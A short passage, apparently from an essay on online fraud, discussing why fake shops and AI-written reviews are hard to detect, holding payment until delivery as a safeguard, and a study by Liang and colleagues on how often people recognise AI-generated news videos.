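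No register can confirm on the day of purchase that the shop will deliver. A company register can show that a business exists, but a fraudster can register a business. Customer complaints provide some evidence, but AI generation weakens it, because a criminal can open a new shop under a new name before complaints build up and use a model to write favourable reviews. Holding the payment until delivery is the closest equivalent to a passkey because nobody has to judge whether the shop is honest, though a criminal can still send something worthless.

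Invented news is harder still to counter. Liang and colleagues made videos whose first frame came from a real event, so somebody who searched for that image might find genuine footage and conclude that the whole video was real. Viewers who are fooled also have no password to change or payment to stop. People recognised 69 per cent of the videos from openly available generators as AI-generated, but only 53 per cent of those from commercial generators and 41 per cent of those from one commercial generator, Seedance 2.0.
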